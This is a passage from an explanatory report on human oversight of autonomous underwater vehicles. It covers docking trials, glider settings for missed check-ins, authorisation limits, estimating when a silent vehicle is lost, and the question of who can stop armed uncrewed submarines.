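A second control centre can take over only if the navy has prepared for it. The centre needs the secret keys, an up-to-date copy of each vehicle's mission and the authority to change that mission, and the navy must program the vehicles before launch to recognise it as the successor. The keys have to be secure, since posing as the successor would be an obvious way to steal a vehicle. Even if the second centre takes command immediately, it can't reach the vehicles until their next meeting.

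Navies have practised part of this. In the AUKUS trials, operators at Jervis Bay in Australia handed control of a British XLUUV in the United Kingdom back to a British team. Both centres were working and expected the handover, so the trial showed that control can pass between distant teams by agreement. It did not test whether a second team could take control of a vehicle after the first disappeared without warning.

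## Docking under water

A docking station holds a vehicle still, often for hours, while its battery charges. If the station has a link to shore, people can use that time to read what the vehicle has recorded and decide whether it should go out again. But the vehicle first has to find a target well under a metre wide and fit into it with nobody steering.

### From the approach to the departure

The vehicle begins its return by dead reckoning. With an error of 5%, it could be 2 kilometres off after 40 kilometres. In *Stage 1 AUV-Submarine Docking Acoustic Systems*, Heard, Watt and Schattschneider (2013) chose a sound beacon with a range of 2 kilometres for a Canadian design. A vehicle that far off would only just be in range. If it detects no beacon, it has to search for one or surface for a GPS fix.

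Once in range, the vehicle can home on the beacon using several receivers mounted close together. Small differences in the sound reaching each receiver give the beacon's direction. But acoustic fixes arrive only about once a second, according to *Navigating ALICE* (2024), which describes a portable dock from the University of Haifa in Israel. A vehicle travelling at 1.5 metres a second moves 1.5 metres between fixes, which is too far for the last part of the approach.

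The vehicle has to line up with the dock before the final approach. A cone-shaped dock can be entered from only one direction, so the vehicle must stay on the cone's centre line while the current pushes it sideways. Singh, Bellingham and colleagues (2001), in *Docking for an autonomous ocean sampling network*, avoided the need for this alignment by using a vertical pole, which a vehicle can approach from any side. Software from Purdue University plots a path that ends in a straight run through the dock, and plots a new one whenever the vehicle strays too far from it.

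The Purdue vehicle uses a camera for the final metres. Its program finds the brightest pixel in the picture and steers to keep it in the middle. *Underwater Docking Approach and Homing to Enable Persistent Operation* (2021) reports that this method handled changes in water clarity better than more elaborate methods, but that in open water it sometimes mistook the sun for the dock.

The Canadian company International Submarine Engineering (ISE) put a pattern of lights on its dock so that the vehicle can use them to calculate the dock's position, speed and angle. Alden's *Beneath the Waves* describes a docking in which the vehicle switched from sonar to camera at 8 metres and began its final run at 3.5 metres. The vehicle treats an attempt as failed if it loses the lights, travels too far or gets no latch signal within a set time. It then backs away and can try again later.

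The latch can be simple. *A Passive Capture Latch for ODYSSEY-Class AUVs* (Bowen, 1998) describes one that Woods Hole built for the Odyssey, an AUV from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Two titanium arms form a V, 61 centimetres wide at the tips, which guides the dock's pole towards the vehicle's nose. The pole pushes a bar aside, and a spring closes the bar behind it. Magnetic switches then show whether the bar has closed and whether the pole is inside.

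A latched vehicle may still be in the wrong position for charging. In the Woods Hole dock, a motorised carriage slides along the pole and presses the vehicle into place, bringing a coil on the vehicle within about 3 millimetres of one on the dock. The coils can pass power and data without metal contacts. Five more switches show whether the vehicle is properly seated, according to Bowen and Peters (1998) in *A Deep Sea Docking Station for ODYSSEY Class Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*.

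MIT News warned during early tests that a battery charging in a closed compartment can give off gas and explode. The pressure reading that Seaglider pilots check before a recovery could reveal a build-up of this gas.

After the vehicle has passed on its data and loaded its orders, a motor turns a cam to open the bar, and the propeller pushes the vehicle backwards. Another switch confirms that the pole has gone. If the motor or the dock fails, the latch holds the vehicle indefinitely. The owner of a stuck Odyssey at least knows where to find it, whereas a glider that fails usually floats away. However, no other vehicle can use the dock while the Odyssey is stuck there.

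### Who can hold the vehicle

MBARI ran a cable from shore to a cone on the seabed in Monterey Bay. According to the staff page *Rob McEwen*, operators ashore could recharge the vehicle, copy the data from its last mission, load the next mission and launch the vehicle again.

Docking gives people much more information than a satellite call does. *Autonomous Docking between a Mobile Subsea Docking Station and an AUV* (Dahn, Gaudig and colleagues) describes a dock from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, with a short-range link of up to 100 megabits a second. A gigabyte takes 80 seconds to transfer at that rate, but would take 89 days at the 130 bytes a second of Redwing's satellite calls. With a cabled dock, a pilot can look through the sonar images and the complete track.

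The pilot also has far longer to do so than the 197 seconds that sbu01 allowed, because a vehicle in a cabled dock can wait until the next day while somebody finishes reading, thinks it over and asks a colleague.

But the dock gives this control only if the vehicle needs an order to leave. If it leaves by default once its battery is full, the dock only gives people a longer window in which to object. Once it has left, nobody can use the dock to recall it.

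Woods Hole's dock had a satellite buoy instead of a cable. Singh and Yoerger, in *AOSN MURI*, explain that the dock ran on batteries, so it slept most of the time and woke every two hours. It drew 35 watts awake and a tenth of a watt asleep, so it would average about 0.7 watts if it woke for two minutes each time. An order could therefore wait almost two hours in the buoy while the vehicle sat in the dock below. The satellite carried only short, heavily compressed data, and the dock stored the rest.

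A mission from this dock could start in three ways. The vehicle could follow a stored schedule, people ashore could send a new schedule by satellite, or a reading from the dock's own sensors could trigger a launch. People ashore could arm or disarm the sensor trigger. If the satellite link failed, the vehicle would keep going out on the stored schedule, which makes sense for ocean sampling. An operator who wanted a person to approve every mission could use much the same equipment but have the vehicle stay docked until a new order arrived.

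A dock with no link at all can still charge the vehicle, store its data and give it orders, but the orders date from the last visit by a ship. Suppose the owner cancels the survey a day after the ship leaves. The dock will go on issuing the old missions until a ship returns, and each docking will look like a normal check-in in the vehicle's log. A planner counting contacts with people should leave these dockings out.

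DFKI's dock is a vehicle on a cable below a supply ship. People can take part in the docking and in what happens afterwards. The dock and the AUV agree on a course, and every message also goes to the ship for approval. The dock, the AUV or the ship can cancel the docking at any point. After a failed attempt, the AUV can wait for a person's orders, start again by itself or go to a safe waiting area, depending on how the operator set up the mission.

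### What the trials found

| Dock | Water | Result | Main problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woods Hole, pole on a mooring, 1998 | Labrador Sea in winter, 500 m deep | No test of latching | Bent pole, stuck carriage |
| MBARI, cabled cone, by 2006 | Open ocean, fairly shallow | 4 successes in a row | None reported in those four |
| ISE, towed cone, 2021 | At sea, very murky | 6 dockings | Failed attempts not counted |
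| Purdue, fixed dock | Pool | 12 of 17 | Strong water jets |
| Purdue, dock on a rowed dinghy | Pool | 5 of 10 | Dock moved and turned |
| Purdue, dock on a dinghy | Lake Superior | Much lower than in the pool; no figure | Murk, waves, currents, poor starting positions |
| DFKI, dock on a cable, 2024 | Tank, AUV at rest | 13 of 18 recorded trials | Sensitive to control settings |
| Haifa, portable dock, 2024 | Haifa Bay, calm | 2 attempts, no latching reported | Vehicle hit the dock too fast |

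Woods Hole chose the hardest conditions. Frye reports in *AOSN MURI* that the two-way satellite link worked throughout the deployment of about two weeks, although waves often washed over the buoy and it went down to 140 metres while the crew was installing the mooring. The pole bent by a few degrees, probably during the installation, and the carriage apparently stuck on it, where it would not have triggered any of the switches that indicate its position. Bowen and Peters recommended adding a camera because people on the ship had found it hard to picture what was happening 500 metres down.

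The team had also disabled the bar in the latch for every mission to the dock on that cruise, so the trial tested the mooring and its link but could not show that a vehicle would stay attached. A latch of the same design had worked more than fifty times elsewhere. That September, in Cape Cod Bay, the dock's buoy flooded through a pinched seal and the team had to replace it. Faults like this can cut a dock's link to people even when the vehicle and the latch are working.

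MBARI's trials are the best evidence that the whole cycle can work at sea. McEwen, Hobson and colleagues (2008), in *Docking Control System for a 54-cm-Diameter (21-in) AUV*, report four consecutive dockings in the open ocean that included downloading data, loading a new mission, charging, and switching the vehicle completely off and on. Four is a small number, though, and a system that worked only half the time would still have a 1 in 16 chance of succeeding four times in a row. Hobson, McEwen and colleagues (2007), in *The Development and Ocean Testing of an AUV Docking Station*, say that they designed the dock for depths of up to 4 kilometres but demonstrated it in much shallower water. The project ended in 2006, and MBARI converted the vehicle to photograph the seabed.

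Purdue's team docked successfully in 12 of 17 attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 47% to 87%. The team calculates that a vehicle with a 70% chance of docking on each attempt has a 99% chance of succeeding by the fourth. The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but an algal bloom that hides the light on the first attempt will probably hide it on the next three.

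The same team tested the earlier part of the approach 48 times on a small lake. Each time, the vehicle came within 2 metres of the point where the camera would take over, according to its own position estimates. But it kept surfacing for GPS fixes and travelled on the surface until it was 20 metres from that point. A vehicle arriving after hours under water would start with a much larger position error.

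DFKI designed its method to dock two moving vehicles, but it tested the method with both moving only in simulation. There, the dock reached an AUV that was turning, changing speed or drifting in a crosscurrent of half a metre a second. The simulation had no communication delays and gave the software each vehicle's exact position. In the tank, the AUV stayed still because it had no room to move. The team had also put about 3 centimetres of foam on the dock to protect the vehicles. The foam prevented a full connection, so the team judged success by how close the dock came to the AUV.

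In Haifa Bay, the vehicle found the dock both times but hit it at about half a metre a second. The team plans to limit the final approach to 0.1 metres a second. ISE's vehicle backs away by itself after a failed attempt, but at this stage the Haifa Bay system still needed a person to step in each time.

Marine Technology News' *ISE Completes Phase 1B of Autonomous AUV Docking Test* describes ten days of tests in which the vehicle docked without help. The result is encouraging because visibility was very poor. Docking matters even more under ice, where a vehicle can't just surface. In *The ARTEMIS under-ice AUV docking system*, Kimball, Clark and colleagues (2018) combined dead reckoning, sound and cameras so that a vehicle could find its way back to a shaft in the ice and latch on without an operator.

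By January 2026, Marine Technology News was reporting that docking had begun as a manual process and that the latest docks could automatically charge a vehicle, exchange data with it and update its mission. The main trials since ISE's have involved a dock that is harder to reach than any of these.

### Returning to a submarine

A submarine can launch an AUV fairly easily, but recovering one is much harder because the submarine is moving and waves may disturb it. In Heard and colleagues' concept, the AUV goes to an agreed area at the end of its mission and circles there to save power. At an agreed time it switches on its beacon. The submarine listens for the beacon from up to 2 kilometres away, so the uncrewed vehicle is the first to risk counter-detection.

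The submarine then sends a single coded sound and takes a course parallel to the AUV's, a little faster and some distance to one side. The AUV turns towards it by an angle β. If the AUV was travelling at speed *V*, it has to speed up to *V*/cos β to keep moving forward at the same rate while it crosses the distance *D* between the two courses. The crossing takes

*t* = *D*/(*V* tan β).

For an AUV travelling at 1 metre a second, with the submarine's course 300 metres to the side and a turn of 30 degrees, this is 8 minutes 40 seconds. To meet the AUV, a submarine moving at 1.5 metres a second should be 260 metres behind when the AUV turns. This brings the AUV to within 10 to 30 metres of the dock, where a more precise system has to take over. The team kept acoustic messages to a minimum because such messages are unreliable and others may hear them.

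In May 2025, the UK submarine HMS Astute launched and recovered an Iver4 900 AUV in the Mediterranean under Project Scylla. The first tests, from a submarine of the same class, took place in December 2024. Scott reports in *UK sets IOC goal for submarine AUV launch and recovery capability* that the system is designed to work through a standard 533-millimetre torpedo tube while the submarine is submerged and moving. The defence ministry plans for it to reach initial operating capability, the first stage of service, in the financial year ending in March 2027. The Royal Navy lists reconnaissance, underwater communications and seabed warfare among the system's uses. In its announcement, the navy calls the trial a success but doesn't say how many attempts were made, so a planner can't use the trial to estimate how often a recovery will fail.

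Once the vehicle is back in the tube, the crew can read its full record and decide whether to send it out again, as operators ashore can with a cabled dock. People ashore may not hear about the decision until much later, because a submarine on patrol avoids transmitting. The navy therefore has to decide before the patrol which missions the crew can approve alone.

### Forty kilometres to the dock

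Suppose an AUV works 40 kilometres from its dock and travels at 1.5 metres a second. The trip takes

40,000 ÷ 1.5 = 26,667 seconds,

or about 7 hours 24 minutes each way. The return trip takes nearly 15 hours.

Purdue's team says most AUVs can run for 12 to 24 hours. A vehicle that runs for 12 hours can't make the trip, and one that runs for 24 has just over nine hours left for work, or less if it keeps energy in reserve for searching and repeated docking attempts. A current adds to the travel time even if it helps in one direction. If it speeds the vehicle up by half a metre a second on the way out and slows it by as much on the way back, the round trip takes 16 hours 40 minutes.

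A vehicle with running time *E* and speed *v* spends a share 2*d*/(*vE*) of that time travelling to and from a dock at distance *d*. To keep this share below a quarter, a vehicle with 24 hours of energy has to work within about 16 kilometres of the dock. An XLUUV that can run for 20 days at the same speed would spend only 3% of its time travelling to and from a dock 40 kilometres away.

Surfacing is much faster than docking. A vehicle 200 metres down that climbs and dives at half a metre a second needs about 13 minutes to surface and return, plus the time for the call. In the formula for the best gap between check-ins, a docking made only to get orders would therefore take 15 hours of the vehicle's time, compared with less than half an hour for surfacing. But an AUV with a 24-hour battery has to go somewhere to recharge anyway. If it would dock for power, checking in on the same trip adds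 almost no time, apart from any wait for approval.

Moving the dock closer can shorten the trip. If a surface craft brings it to within 10 kilometres, the return trip falls to about 3 hours 40 minutes. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) describes a Purdue dock that can ride on a surface craft or another AUV. Its software plans the routes of docks and vehicles together, and the team has tried this planning on a short mission in Lake Superior.

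### Docks compared with surfacing

| Option | What people can do | Cost and location | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite call at the surface | Read a short report; redirect or stop the vehicle | Cheap; almost anywhere without ice | Antenna and radio signal for minutes |
| Cabled dock | Read the full record; hold the vehicle | Needs a seabed station and a cable; fixed | Nothing above water, but homing sounds at a fixed place |
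| Moored dock with a buoy | Read a summary; send or withhold a mission | No cable to shore, but batteries run down; fixed | Buoy visible all the time |
| Dock with no link | Nothing until a ship visits | No link to maintain; fixed | Homing sounds |
| Dock on a ship or submarine | Crew can read the full record and hold the vehicle | Ties up a vessel; can move | Ship visible; submarine may have to make a sound |

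Docks are still uncommon, partly because of their cost. Purdue's team also blames the difficulty of fitting different AUVs into one dock and steering them into it reliably. A dock could still save money for a research group that now sends people out by boat to collect, recharge and redeploy each vehicle, provided the vehicle returns often enough. A dock is harder to justify for a few missions a year. It is also harder to justify along a pipeline thousands of kilometres long, which is why DFKI wanted one that moves.

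A fixed dock also gives an opponent a place to wait for the vehicle, which has to return there. The Haifa dock makes no sound, which makes it harder to find by listening, but it hangs from a floating frame that anyone nearby could see.

An operator can combine docking with surfacing. If a vehicle docks once a day and surfaces once midway between dockings, an order waits at most about 12 hours instead of 24, and somebody can still review the full record every day before letting the vehicle leave. If the dock fails, the vehicle can surface and report the failure.

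## When a check-in is missed

When a check-in is missed, the vehicle has called and received no reply, so it must act without new orders. The pilot has heard nothing and can't tell whether the vehicle is in rough seas or on the seabed. Because they can't communicate, both depend on rules that somebody chose before the dive.

### Trying again

When a call fails, a Seaglider first redials. If every attempt fails, it marks the unsent files to send later, adds one to its count of missed sessions and dives again, according to the University of Washington Applied Physics Laboratory.

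A session counts as missed unless it finishes. The glider downloads its command file first, so it can receive new commands, lose the connection while sending data, and still record the session as missed. The pilot can check whether new settings arrived by reading the next dive's log, which lists the settings in use.

The glider may also have a second telephone number, which helps if the main shore modem fails but not if the glider's antenna is damaged. *Piloting Parameters*, a guide to Kongsberg's version of the Seaglider, describes how the glider switches between the two. If all its attempts on the first number fail, it uses the second at the next surfacing, then switches back after one successful session. Until a broken main modem is repaired, the glider therefore connects only after every other dive, or about every ten hours if dives last five hours.

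### Choosing what happens after several misses

A setting called $N_NOCOMM limits how many dives a Seaglider may make without a complete session before it does something more drastic. Another, $NOCOMM_ACTION, determines what that is. Its value is a sum, and each number in the sum switches on one behaviour. APL-UW lists ten, including these:

| Number | What the glider does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
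| 2 | Stays at the surface and keeps calling | It drifts, and ships or strangers can reach it |
| 4 | Keeps diving, but waits longer at the surface each time | More exposure on every dive |
| 8 | Heads for an escape point, or along a fixed heading if it has none | It abandons its survey |
| 16 | Dives repeatedly around its present position | It uses energy without getting anywhere |
| 64 | After twice as many misses, waits 30 times longer between calls when holding at the surface | The pilot may wait four hours to reach it |
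| 128 | Sends its position as a text message | It still needs a working satellite antenna |

If the pilot chooses none of these, the glider continues its mission, floating as high as it can at each surfacing to improve its chances of connecting.

APL-UW's worked example sets $N_NOCOMM to 10 and $NOCOMM_ACTION to 21, which is 1 + 4 + 16. The 1 in that sum makes the glider float high after one missed check-in instead of waiting for ten. After ten misses, or about 50 hours if each dive takes five hours, the glider tries to hold its position and spends extra time at the surface between dives.

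Because 2 takes precedence over 4, 8 and 16, a glider given the sum of 2 and 8 stays where it is and drifts, though a pilot might expect it to go to the escape point and wait there. *RevE software notes* warns that the numbers differ between the university's version of the software and the one from HII, which also built Seagliders. A pilot who copied a value from the wrong manual might not find out until the glider had lost contact.

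The best choice depends on where the vehicle is. Holding at the surface makes sense near a recovery boat but is a poor idea in a shipping lane. The choice also determines where people should look for the vehicle. After 50 hours at 0.25 metres a second, a glider that carried on could be 45 kilometres from its last reported position, though probably close to its planned course. A glider that held its position should still be near where it began holding.

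### The Slocum's watchdog

All these rules depend on working software. A Slocum also has a *watchdog*, a timer on its circuit board that acts if nothing resets it. A GPS fix or an operator's keystroke at the glider's command prompt resets the timer. Either one shows that the glider has reached the surface.

If the timer runs out, the board starts the air pump and a separate satellite beacon, and burns through a wire to release a weight. The beacon uses the Argos system, which can locate the glider to within about 100 metres even if its Iridium telephone has failed. Dropping the weight is a last resort because it can leave the glider stuck at the surface until someone collects it. Teledyne Webb Research suggests then spacing out the glider's calls to save the battery.

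The same 2010 manual gives the time limit as 18 hours in one place and as either 2 or 16 hours in another, depending on how the board is set, so a planner has to check the actual glider. On the 2-hour setting, a glider programmed like Redwing, with nearly nine hours between calls, would drop its weight long before its first planned surfacing. On the 16-hour setting, it still could not go a full day without a GPS fix, even if its owner wanted it to.

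The mission file can set an earlier limit, so that the software brings the glider up before the board drops the weight. In the manual's sample mission, this limit is 7,000 seconds, 200 seconds less than two hours. Teledyne Webb Research's *Slocum G2 Glider Operators Training Guide* (2012) uses 48,600 seconds, or 13.5 hours. If the board allows 16 hours, the glider has two and a half hours to reach the surface and get a fix. At Redwing's average climbing speed, a glider would take about an hour and three-quarters to come up from 1,000 metres, and would rise only 32 metres in 200 seconds.

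The watchdog protects the owner against losing the glider but does little to ensure that anyone can still control it. A Slocum with a working GPS receiver and a broken telephone will reset the timer every time it surfaces, so it could keep diving for weeks even though no one could send it orders.

The Seaglider's watchdog instead restarts the computer if the software hangs, after ten minutes in the example setting. The pilot chooses in advance whether the glider then resumes diving or stays at the surface. It is set to resume diving in APL-UW's example and to stay at the surface in a sample log in the *Seaglider File Formats Manual*. Whichever option the pilot chose, a glider that was already holding at the surface returns to holding there after a restart, so a computer crash doesn't cancel a pilot's order to stop.

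### Permission that runs out

By default, Redwing kept going if it couldn't connect. The opposite approach is an *authorisation limit*, the number of dives or hours a vehicle may work before a human must renew its permission. On a Seaglider, a setting called $N_DIVES limits the number of dives. When the glider reaches that number, it stays at the surface and calls repeatedly.

The *Mid-survey Piloting Guide* describes this limit as a safety catch that makes sure somebody regularly monitors the glider. In its example, the limit is 40 dives. When the glider is on dive 38 and everything looks normal, the pilot raises the limit to 50. With five-hour dives, every ten extra dives give the glider about two more days.

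An authorisation limit works without diagnosing what has gone wrong. The glider stops whether its antenna has broken, the base station has failed or the pilot is away, because in each case no new number arrives. A rule based on failed calls would miss the pilot's absence, because calls to an unattended base station still succeed and the count of missed sessions stays at zero.

Pilots have to renew early enough for the glider to receive the new limit. If the limit is ready before the end of dive 38, the glider can collect it then or at the end of dive 39. At the 89% success rate from the North Sea trials, both transfers would fail about 1.2% of the time if failures were independent. Bad weather makes a double failure more likely. Renewing at dive 35 would give three more chances, but permission would be based on slightly older evidence.

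When permission is counted in dives, its length in hours also varies. The University of Washington Applied Physics Laboratory says a dive takes about three hours against strong currents and typically eight where currents are weak, so ten dives could last from 30 to 80 hours. Another setting, $STOP_T, ends the mission at the first surfacing after a fixed date and hour. A planner who has promised that a vehicle will never work more than three days without approval needs a limit in hours, set early enough for the last dive to end within the three days.

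Stopping also has drawbacks. A glider with an expired limit drifts at the surface and calls about every ten minutes, which uses its battery and exposes it to the dangers of surfacing. The piloting guide tells pilots to get it diving again as soon as possible. A team that often forgets to renew the limit will be tempted to set it at 500 and stop worrying about it. The manual's default is zero, which means no limit.

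Renewal is also weak evidence that anyone has thought about the mission. A pilot can raise the limit from 40 to 50 without opening the dive reports, and a script could raise it every two days indefinitely. A team could make the limit a real check by requiring the pilot to record what they read before raising it. This safeguard matters little for a salinity survey but much more for a vehicle that could hurt someone.

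### Settings that prevent every call

A Seaglider's own settings can also stop it from calling, for example when $N_NOSURFACE, which makes some dives end underwater, conflicts with $CALL_NDIVES, which spaces out the calls. Suppose both are set to 2, and the glider is due to call after even-numbered dives, all of which end underwater. It will surface after dives 1, 3 and 5, take position fixes, and dive again without calling. After dives 2, 4 and 6, when a call is due, it will be underwater.

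*Piloting Parameters* warns that unless calls coincide with surfacings, nobody will hear from the glider until it reaches its dive limit or its battery runs low.

Whether a particular glider ever calls depends on where it starts counting dives. The rule for $N_NOSURFACE uses the dive's number, but the definition of $CALL_NDIVES gives only how many dives the glider makes before calling, so it doesn't establish whether the calls fall on even or odd dives. If the count begins with dive 1, the glider never calls. If it begins with dive 2, every call falls on an odd-numbered dive, when the glider surfaces and can call.

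The next table is based on the assumptions that the count begins with dive 1, each dive takes five hours, and the glider skips any call that comes due while it is underwater instead of postponing it.

| Calls due every | $N_NOSURFACE | Dives that end at the surface | Dives followed by a call | Time between calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dive | 2 | Odd | 1, 3, 5 … | 10 hours |
| 2 dives | 2 | Odd | None | No limit |
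| 2 dives | −2 | Even | 2, 4, 6 … | 10 hours |
| 3 dives | 2 | Odd | 3, 9, 15 … | 30 hours |
| 3 dives | −4 | Every fourth | 12, 24, 36 … | 60 hours |

The problems in the last two rows are less dramatic and easier to miss. A pilot who asked for a call every three dives would expect one every 15 hours but get one every 30 or 60. With a positive setting, there are no calls if the number of dives between calls is a multiple of $N_NOSURFACE.

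$N_NOCOMM limits the number of dives without a successful session, but it may not help a glider that never attempts a call. In the University of Washington Applied Physics Laboratory's account of a surfacing, the count of misses goes up after call attempts fail, so such a glider may never record a miss. The caution in *Piloting Parameters* fits this reading, as it mentions only the dive limit and the battery as ways the silence could end. The silence would last just over eight days with $N_DIVES at 40, and could last for months with no limit.

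The simplest protection is to use only one of the two settings at a time. If a mission needs both, the team can use the Seaglider software to run simulated dives on deck and, before launching the glider, write down when it is due to call.

### Lost or only late

When a vehicle misses a check-in, the pilot ashore has to judge how likely it is that the vehicle is lost. As an illustration with invented rates, suppose that a healthy vehicle misses 5% of its check-in windows and that 0.1% of vehicles are lost on each dive. A lost vehicle misses every window after that.

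If a million vehicles each make one dive, a thousand are lost. Of the 999,000 healthy ones, 5%, or 49,950, miss the check-in window. The pilots therefore hear nothing from 50,950 vehicles, and only 1,000 of those, about 2%, are lost. This calculation applies Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives.

On the next dive, about 50 of the silent healthy vehicles are lost, and 5% of the rest miss another check-in. Repeating the calculation gives these figures.

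| Misses in a row | Lost vehicles | Healthy but silent | Chance that a silent vehicle is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 49,950 | 2% |
| 2 | 1,050 | 2,495 | 30% |
| 3 | 1,052 | 125 | 89% |

The number of lost vehicles hardly changes. The chance of loss rises because healthy vehicles keep reporting and drop out of the silent group.

A team can use these figures to choose when to sound an alarm. With five-hour dives, a healthy glider would miss two windows in a row roughly once in three months, and three in a row about once in five years. The Woods Hole team, with 26 gliders deployed, would get a false alarm about every three days if it acted on two misses, or about every two months if it waited for three. Waiting for the third miss delays the response by another five hours. A team could reasonably start easy checks after two misses and send a boat only after three.

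### Why bad weather changes the answer

The calculation assumes that misses are independent, but at sea they often share a cause. A storm that prevents one call will probably still be blowing five hours later, and the Antarctic wave buoys mentioned earlier had outages of up to five days.

Suppose storms cover 5% of windows, and a healthy vehicle misses 80% of its windows in a storm but only about 1% in calm weather. Its overall miss rate is still 5%. If each storm lasts for at least three windows, the chance of loss is about 2% after one miss, 3% after two and 4% after three. After three misses, a pilot who relied on the earlier table would believe the vehicle was almost certainly lost, when it had a 96% chance of being fine.

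Checking the weather recovers most of the lost information. With the same rates, two misses in a row mean about a 90% chance that the vehicle is lost in calm weather, but about 0.3% in a storm, if the storm doesn't itself make a loss more likely. The pilot can therefore learn more from a forecast for the vehicle's position than from waiting another five hours.

Check-ins from other vehicles can also help the pilot locate the fault. If six gliders in different oceans all miss their calls on one afternoon, the fault is almost certainly in the shore computer or the satellite service. The pilot should test those before doing anything about the gliders.

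Besides being lost or late, the vehicle may be working normally with a dead radio and following its default behaviour. Operators can use text messages and the separate Argos beacon to distinguish this case from a sinking. Without them, a search plan has to cover both the last known position and wherever the default behaviour would have taken the vehicle.

### Missed reports from submarines

Navies respond in stages when a crewed submarine misses a check-in. NATO members and many other navies first declare SUBLOOK, when a submarine has failed to report and its safety is in doubt. If it stays silent, they declare SUBMISS and treat it as missing. They declare SUBSUNK when there is strong reason to believe it has sunk. Each stage brings in more ships, aircraft and rescue equipment. The time allowed before each alert depends on the navy and on the submarine's orders, but staff ashore have to know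 it beforehand so they can tell when an alert is due.

Without scheduled check-ins, a submarine can be lost for days before anyone raises a formal alarm. The US submarine Scorpion sank in the Atlantic on 22 May 1968 while sailing home under radio silence. Nobody expected to hear from it before it reached Norfolk, Virginia, so the US Navy declared it missing only on 27 May, after it failed to arrive.

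The Argentine submarine ARA San Juan was in regular contact before it disappeared with 44 people aboard. Early on 15 November 2017, its captain reported that seawater had entered through the ventilation system, reached a battery compartment and caused a short circuit and the start of a fire. The submarine continued towards its base at Mar del Plata. The last contact was at about 07:30.

The captain's report should have changed how people ashore interpreted the silence that followed. Suppose a fault like this raises the chance of loss before the next check-in from 0.1% to 5%, and a healthy submarine misses 5% of its check-ins. After one missed check-in, the chance that the submarine is lost is about 51%, compared with 2% without the warning. A fixed rule of waiting for two or three misses would be far too slow. The same applies to a glider whose last status report showed a leak.

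The navy made its search public on 17 November. Its spokesman said that a submarine that had lost communications was supposed to surface, so searchers looked both on the surface and underwater. If it was stuck underwater, the crew had about seven days of oxygen. On 18 November the navy reported seven attempted satellite calls that might have come from the submarine. Two days later it announced that they had not. A false sign of life like this is dangerous because searchers could wrongly conclude that the submarine had not sunk before the call. Any rule that cancels an alarm because of a signal needs a way to confirm who sent it.

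On 23 November the navy announced that underwater microphones used to detect nuclear tests had recorded a sound consistent with an explosion at 10:51 on the 15th, a little over three hours after the last contact. A year later the company Ocean Infinity used a group of AUVs to find the wreck just over 900 metres down. More frequent check-ins would have started the search sooner and narrowed the area, but they would probably not have saved the crew unless an earlier exchange had persuaded the captain to surface and stay there.

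### Months under the ice

A missed check-in means much less when nobody expects the vehicle to answer. In January 2018 a team led by the University of Washington launched three Seagliders and four drifting floats to explore the water beneath the Dotson Ice Shelf in West Antarctica. Sound sources moored in the area let the gliders estimate their positions without GPS. The gliders could return to open water in front of the shelf and call in during summer, but sea ice covered that water in winter, so months could pass between contacts. Vehicles from the group reported again about a year after the launch.

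Suppose a healthy glider under winter ice has only a 1% chance of making contact after each dive, with the same 0.1% chance of loss per dive. After 100 silent dives, or about three weeks, the chance that it is lost is around 16%. The pilot would have estimated nearly 10% from the number of dives alone, so these 100 missed check-ins are much less informative than the three in open water.

The vehicle has to carry better rules to make up for this. APL-UW's manual includes general settings for Seagliders that work under ice. One compares the water temperature *T* with its freezing point *T*_f, since water close to freezing is likely to have ice above it. The glider surfaces only if

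*T* > *T*_f + *m*(*c* − 1),

where *m* is a safety margin and *c* is a code for the ice conditions, taken from a map stored aboard. With a freezing point of −1.9°C and the example margin of 0.3 degrees, a code of 1 lets the glider come up in any water above −1.9°C. A code of 3 requires water above −1.3°C.

If the glider surfaced only when the water was warm enough, it might never surface. Other settings make it attempt extra surfacings after a chosen number of dives and determine which dives end with an extra or a forced attempt. The risk of hitting ice therefore increases the longer the glider goes without a check-in.

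The escape behaviour is also more useful here than in the open ocean. A glider that has lost its position can follow a fixed heading towards open water. It steers to one side of that heading and switches to the other when the seabed becomes 5% shallower than at the last switch. This method is crude, but it needs only a compass and a depth measurement.

Rules that are safe elsewhere can be harmful under an ice shelf. A glider that responds to a fault by floating up will press against the ice, where it can't transmit or be recovered. An authorisation limit has the same problem if the vehicle stops when its permission expires. To get through six months of winter on five-hour dives, a glider would need permission for about 860 dives, which would barely restrict it. A better rule would have the glider head for open water when its permission runs out and stop only once it gets there.

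Rán, an AUV about seven metres long belonging to the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, worked under the same shelf on a much shorter schedule. Over 27 days in 2022 it travelled more than 1,000 kilometres beneath the ice, reaching 17 kilometres in. At about 2 metres a second, it would have spent some 140 hours out of contact, spread over repeated dives. Its team programmed each route in advance and met the vehicle when it came out. At that speed, even an immediate recall from the farthest point would have taken nearly two and a half hours to bring it back to the edge of the ice.

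In January 2024 Rán went under the shelf again and did not reach its meeting point. The team searched by sound and from the air and found nothing. The missed meeting was much stronger evidence of a loss than a missed satellite call, since a working Rán would almost always have come back. Once enough time had passed for its battery to run out, the team could rule out a late return, because Rán needed power to move.

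Nobody knows what went wrong. The team suspects that Rán had a problem and that something then kept it from getting out, but the records that could explain this are still aboard, along with all the measurements from its last dive. The maps it made in 2022, which showed patterns in the underside of the ice that nobody had seen before, survived because the team had recovered Rán and copied its data between dives.

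## How much control check-ins give over armed vehicles

When Rán failed to come back from under the ice, its owners lost the vehicle and the measurements from one dive. An armed vehicle that works perfectly can do more harm than that if it carries out an order after people ashore have changed their minds. Navies have begun testing armed vehicles, but they have published much more about what the vehicles can launch than about who can stop them.

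### Excalibur, Ghost Shark and CAMP

On 13 September 2026 the Royal Navy's Excalibur launched an American Mk 48 heavyweight torpedo at a test range off the west coast of Scotland. *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) calls this a "live firing", the first by either country from an uncrewed underwater vessel. However, *British drone submarine fires torpedo off Scotland* (Allison, 2026) reports that the weapon was an exercise torpedo and that the test was meant to prove it would work with the vehicle mechanically, electrically and in software.

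Excalibur carried a special system "to fire and control" the torpedo, according to Shephard's *AUKUS heavyweight torpedo test raises questions over future armed UUV requirements*. A crewed submarine can steer a Mk 48 after launch through a wire that unreels behind the torpedo. If Excalibur had the same arrangement, it could have redirected the torpedo, but a person could have done so only through a working link to Excalibur. Neither government appears to have disclosed whether there was such a link, who gave the order to fire, or whether that person gave it before or during the dive.

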